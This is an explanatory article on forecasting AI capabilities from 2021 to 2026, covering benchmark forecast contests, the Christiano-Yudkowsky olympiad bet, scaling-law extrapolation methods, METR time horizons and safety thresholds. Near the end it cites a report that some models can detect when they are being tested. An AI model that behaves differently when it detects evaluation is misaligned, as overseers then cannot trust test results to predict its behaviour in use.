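A test score also depends on the harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into small interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can draw on at each step.

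Both results came out on the same day, so the difference does not reflect progress in the model. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare the model with others, because its standard harness does not favour any developer. The higher figure may be the better guide for customers whose software uses OpenAI's features, at least for tasks like these games.

Good context management can partly make up for a lack of long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues would regard as covering up a weakness. That matters to a researcher who wants to know what the model itself can do, but much less to someone who only needs the task done. Morris and colleagues would also have to choose between harnesses if they added ARC-AGI-3 to their index. Astra would appear weak at unfamiliar games with one harness, but that weakness would almost disappear with the other.

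## Forecasts of model abilities and how they turned out, 2021–2026

Since 2021, several groups have published forecasts of what future models would be able to do and checked them later. Developers and governments want to know this in advance, and benchmark scores only measure models that already exist.

### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems from his own group. The best score on it was then 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first predictions with the results.

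| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, images altered to mislead | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, and both language results fell at the far upper end. The contest website limited how wide a range could be, which explains some of their overconfidence. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict MATH without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, even for 2026.

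The forecast for the best MATH score was 12.7%. On the day the forecasts were due to be judged, a paper reported that Google's model Minerva had scored 50.3%, up from the previous best of 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. The best MATH score by then was 69.6%. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, so the result was near the middle of his range. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate. The paid forecasters were roughly right on MATH this time but far off on MMLU again. Most of the improvements Steinhardt had listed also happened, though he had forgotten that larger models would train on more text.

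### The olympiad gold medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives their estimates of the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which were less than 8% for Christiano and more than 16% for Yudkowsky.

They also agreed how much credit each would get. If the medal came, Yudkowsky would earn

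log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

which doubles the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's. If it did not, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. The difference is large because both men thought a medal unlikely, so its absence would have told observers little. Christiano added that neither had thought about the question very carefully and that it would be reasonable to change one's mind less than this.

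Google's and OpenAI's systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on general questions, had given it 2.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups also underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. On average, the experts had given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

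The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend. This result gives only limited support to extending trends in AI, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, and MATH scores had hardly moved before Minerva.

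Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about progress, because the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had written in 2022 that a medal depends heavily on which problems come up. But luck does not fully explain the low forecasts, because he had given even a silver or bronze only about a 20% chance.

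### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest website asked its readers to predict that year's AI progress. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
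|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The forecasts look better than those of 2021, though some respondents already knew o3's results, which OpenAI announced around the time of the survey. Those results raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%.

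Epoch AI suggests that the forecast on Cybench was low because some respondents judged the tasks to be hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The SWE-bench forecast may have been too high because the test itself was flawed. Epoch AI doubted this, since earlier reviews had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. But in February 2026, The Decoder reported, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark has 500 problems, so a model that solved all of them correctly might have scored only 84%.

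SWE-bench was also a clear miss for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes, month by month, how AI might automate its own development and surpass people. It predicted that the best score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Faulty checks can't explain the whole gap. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule.

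The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. It is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects faster progress, because the group had dropped its older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. The scenario was also never a consensus forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland expected superhuman AI programmers in about 2030, three years later than in the scenario.

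Bolder predictions did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, which it marks as mostly false. It also lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, although a later OpenAI model settled the forced version of Navier–Stokes in September 2026.

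Expert panels continued to underestimate progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score a model would achieve on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

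The forecast was too low, since the question was about the published score, but that score is weak evidence that the model's ability was five years ahead of schedule. A reader pointed out in the comments that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. A score of 33% on 15 problems is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

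Newer forecasts have gone out of date even faster. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that one of several predictions made in mid-January, about the length of software tasks AI could complete, had proved clearly too cautious by early March.

### Extrapolating from small models

These forecasts relied on people's judgement. Developers can also forecast a larger model's scores by training a series of small models and extending the trend in their scores. They usually predict the larger model's loss first, then convert it into a test score using the relationship between loss and score in the small models.

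The second stage often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that scores, once suitably transformed, closely followed the expected straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

Researchers at Apple replied that developers can skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to the amount of training computation C:

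−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants for each task. Suppose a small model scores 10% and α is 0.15. A hundred times as much computation halves the left-hand side, which turns 10% into its square root, 32%. Another hundredfold increase gives 56%. This predicted larger models better than the two-stage method, in which the errors of both stages add up. The two studies are compatible, since the formula holds for models with a fixed amount of training text per weight, and the Apple researchers tested it on popular benchmarks and models of up to 17 billion weights.

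Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a separate reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 0.02 and the strongest wrong one 0.01, and so answer correctly. If a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05, it answers incorrectly, even though it gives the right option twice the probability that the small model did. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option changes too, and smooth trends in loss don't provide that.

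### Using other benchmarks, extra training and hints

Training a series of small models is expensive, and a laboratory's results may not apply to another company's models. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use published scores instead. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, the method compresses each model's benchmark results into a few numbers, s₁ to s_k, that stand for underlying abilities. It then fits

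score on a new task = σ(w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k + b),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the weights w and constant b belong to the task. Within a family of models, the ability numbers rise with scale at a shared rate, so researchers can estimate them for a larger member. The method predicted scores more accurately than computation or model size did, including on some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

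Ruan and colleagues' approach needs an almost complete table of scores, which new models rarely have. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method that fills in missing scores using whatever results a model already has. However, the paper recommends Ruan and colleagues' approach for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table, which is harder and matters more for safety.

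Neither method helps much if every small model scores at chance. Snell and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They found that models trained further on a task began to succeed at a smaller scale than models given only examples in a prompt. They measured how this threshold moved with the amount of extra training data, then extrapolated to estimate where it would be with none.

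The method, which gives models extra training, predicted when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The full GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation as its 13-billion-weight version, so the method would not have predicted the larger model's new abilities from the smaller one. The researchers don't know whether the extra training speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has.

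Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead. They give a model part of a worked solution, with the final answer removed, and vary how much it sees. Accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, even in models that score almost zero unaided. In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is now the logarithm of training computation, H is the share of the solution the model sees, and the β values are constants. For example, suppose a tenfold increase in computation adds 1.5 to the sum in brackets, and a full hint adds 6. Half the solution then adds 3, which is worth a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers fit the formula to small models with hints of every size and set H to zero to predict a large model without any.

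One test used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the school-maths score of a model trained with 10²³. The forecast came within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary fit missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The larger models already existed, so these were not forecasts of the future. The 3-point result also depended on mixing in predictions from a stronger model that had access to the solution. The other versions need only a written solution, but unsolved problems don't have one.

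*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained on the past scores and losses of open models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

Outsiders often lack the data for forecasting methods based on training computation. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected records of 62 AI systems. Training computation was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026.

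### A steady index and uneven parts

Epoch's Capabilities Index has risen by roughly 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The AI Futures Project's update uses a current value of 161 and a growth rate of 15 points a year. Scores on single tests can still change abruptly while the index rises steadily. If a benchmark's score goes from 10% to 90% over 15 index points, that change will take about a year at this rate, without any acceleration in the index.

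Developers also improve different abilities at different rates. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude models have consistently done better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than expected from their overall index values, although the gap in mathematics may be closing. Predicting these abilities from a forecast of Claude's index value would therefore have underestimated its software engineering and overestimated its mathematics.

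Models' hacking ability has improved faster than expected. Models beat the forecast on Cybench, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the latest results on its cyber tasks were above its own trend. The general index alone would have given no warning of this.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

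chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that k is about 0.58, which gives the following chances of success:

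| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The model's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer because the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. The model fails some five-minute tasks and completes some that take a person a whole day. If difficulty depended only on length, the model would complete nearly every task up to some length and fail beyond it, and the two horizons would almost coincide. The same curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds for 99% reliability, but that is far shorter than the tasks can measure.

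The newest values are unreliable for the opposite reason. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs the model to fail enough long tasks. METR has said that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, was only "at least 16 hours".

METR also replaced its tasks with a larger set in January 2026, which makes older and newer values hard to combine. Costa compared seven systems measured on both sets and found that a doubling on the old one corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one (plausible range 2.0 to 2.6). A graph that joins the two series without adjustment may therefore show progress speeding up when only the tasks have changed.

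The same data can support different verdicts on a forecast, depending on which projection they are compared with. The AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

The group has since come to rely less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon a model would need to replace a company's programmers. It now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds programmers up. If the speed-up is u today, and u − 1 doubles every d months, then the time until it reaches U is

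d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

In the August update, Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 when AI could replace the programmers. Those estimates put that point 21 months away. But a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, and Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. With the other numbers unchanged, the forecast becomes 33 months if today's speed-up is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4. The target is clearer than in forecasts based on time horizons, but the starting point is much harder to measure.

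### Setting safety thresholds in advance

Some AI companies promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for a similar rise in a model's ability to act on its own. Both happened. The median was 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. Many respondents had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

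A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. A company can therefore change its thresholds before a model reaches them.

If abilities can rise quickly between tests, a developer that waits until a model reaches the dangerous level before acting has no time to prepare. Suppose some measure of hacking ability doubles every four months and a developer tests every six. The measure would grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the developer would need to act at about a third of the dangerous level, or lower if the measurement is uncertain. This calculation assumes a steady trend, which the Cybench forecast and the UK institute's results give reason to doubt.

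Researchers disagree about how much warning tests can provide. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that better predictions from small models will help safety teams anticipate the scale at which dangerous abilities appear. Costa thinks forecasts with dates are still possible, but only if forecasters specify the test, its version, and how they joined older results to newer ones.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that test results before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which may act too late if they wait for firm evidence but may adopt ineffective measures if they act early.

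Models can also pass a test before they have the ability it is meant to measure. The best RE-Bench score passed the human baseline in 2025, but Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. A company that used the human baseline as its threshold for automated AI research would have crossed it without having a system that could do that research.
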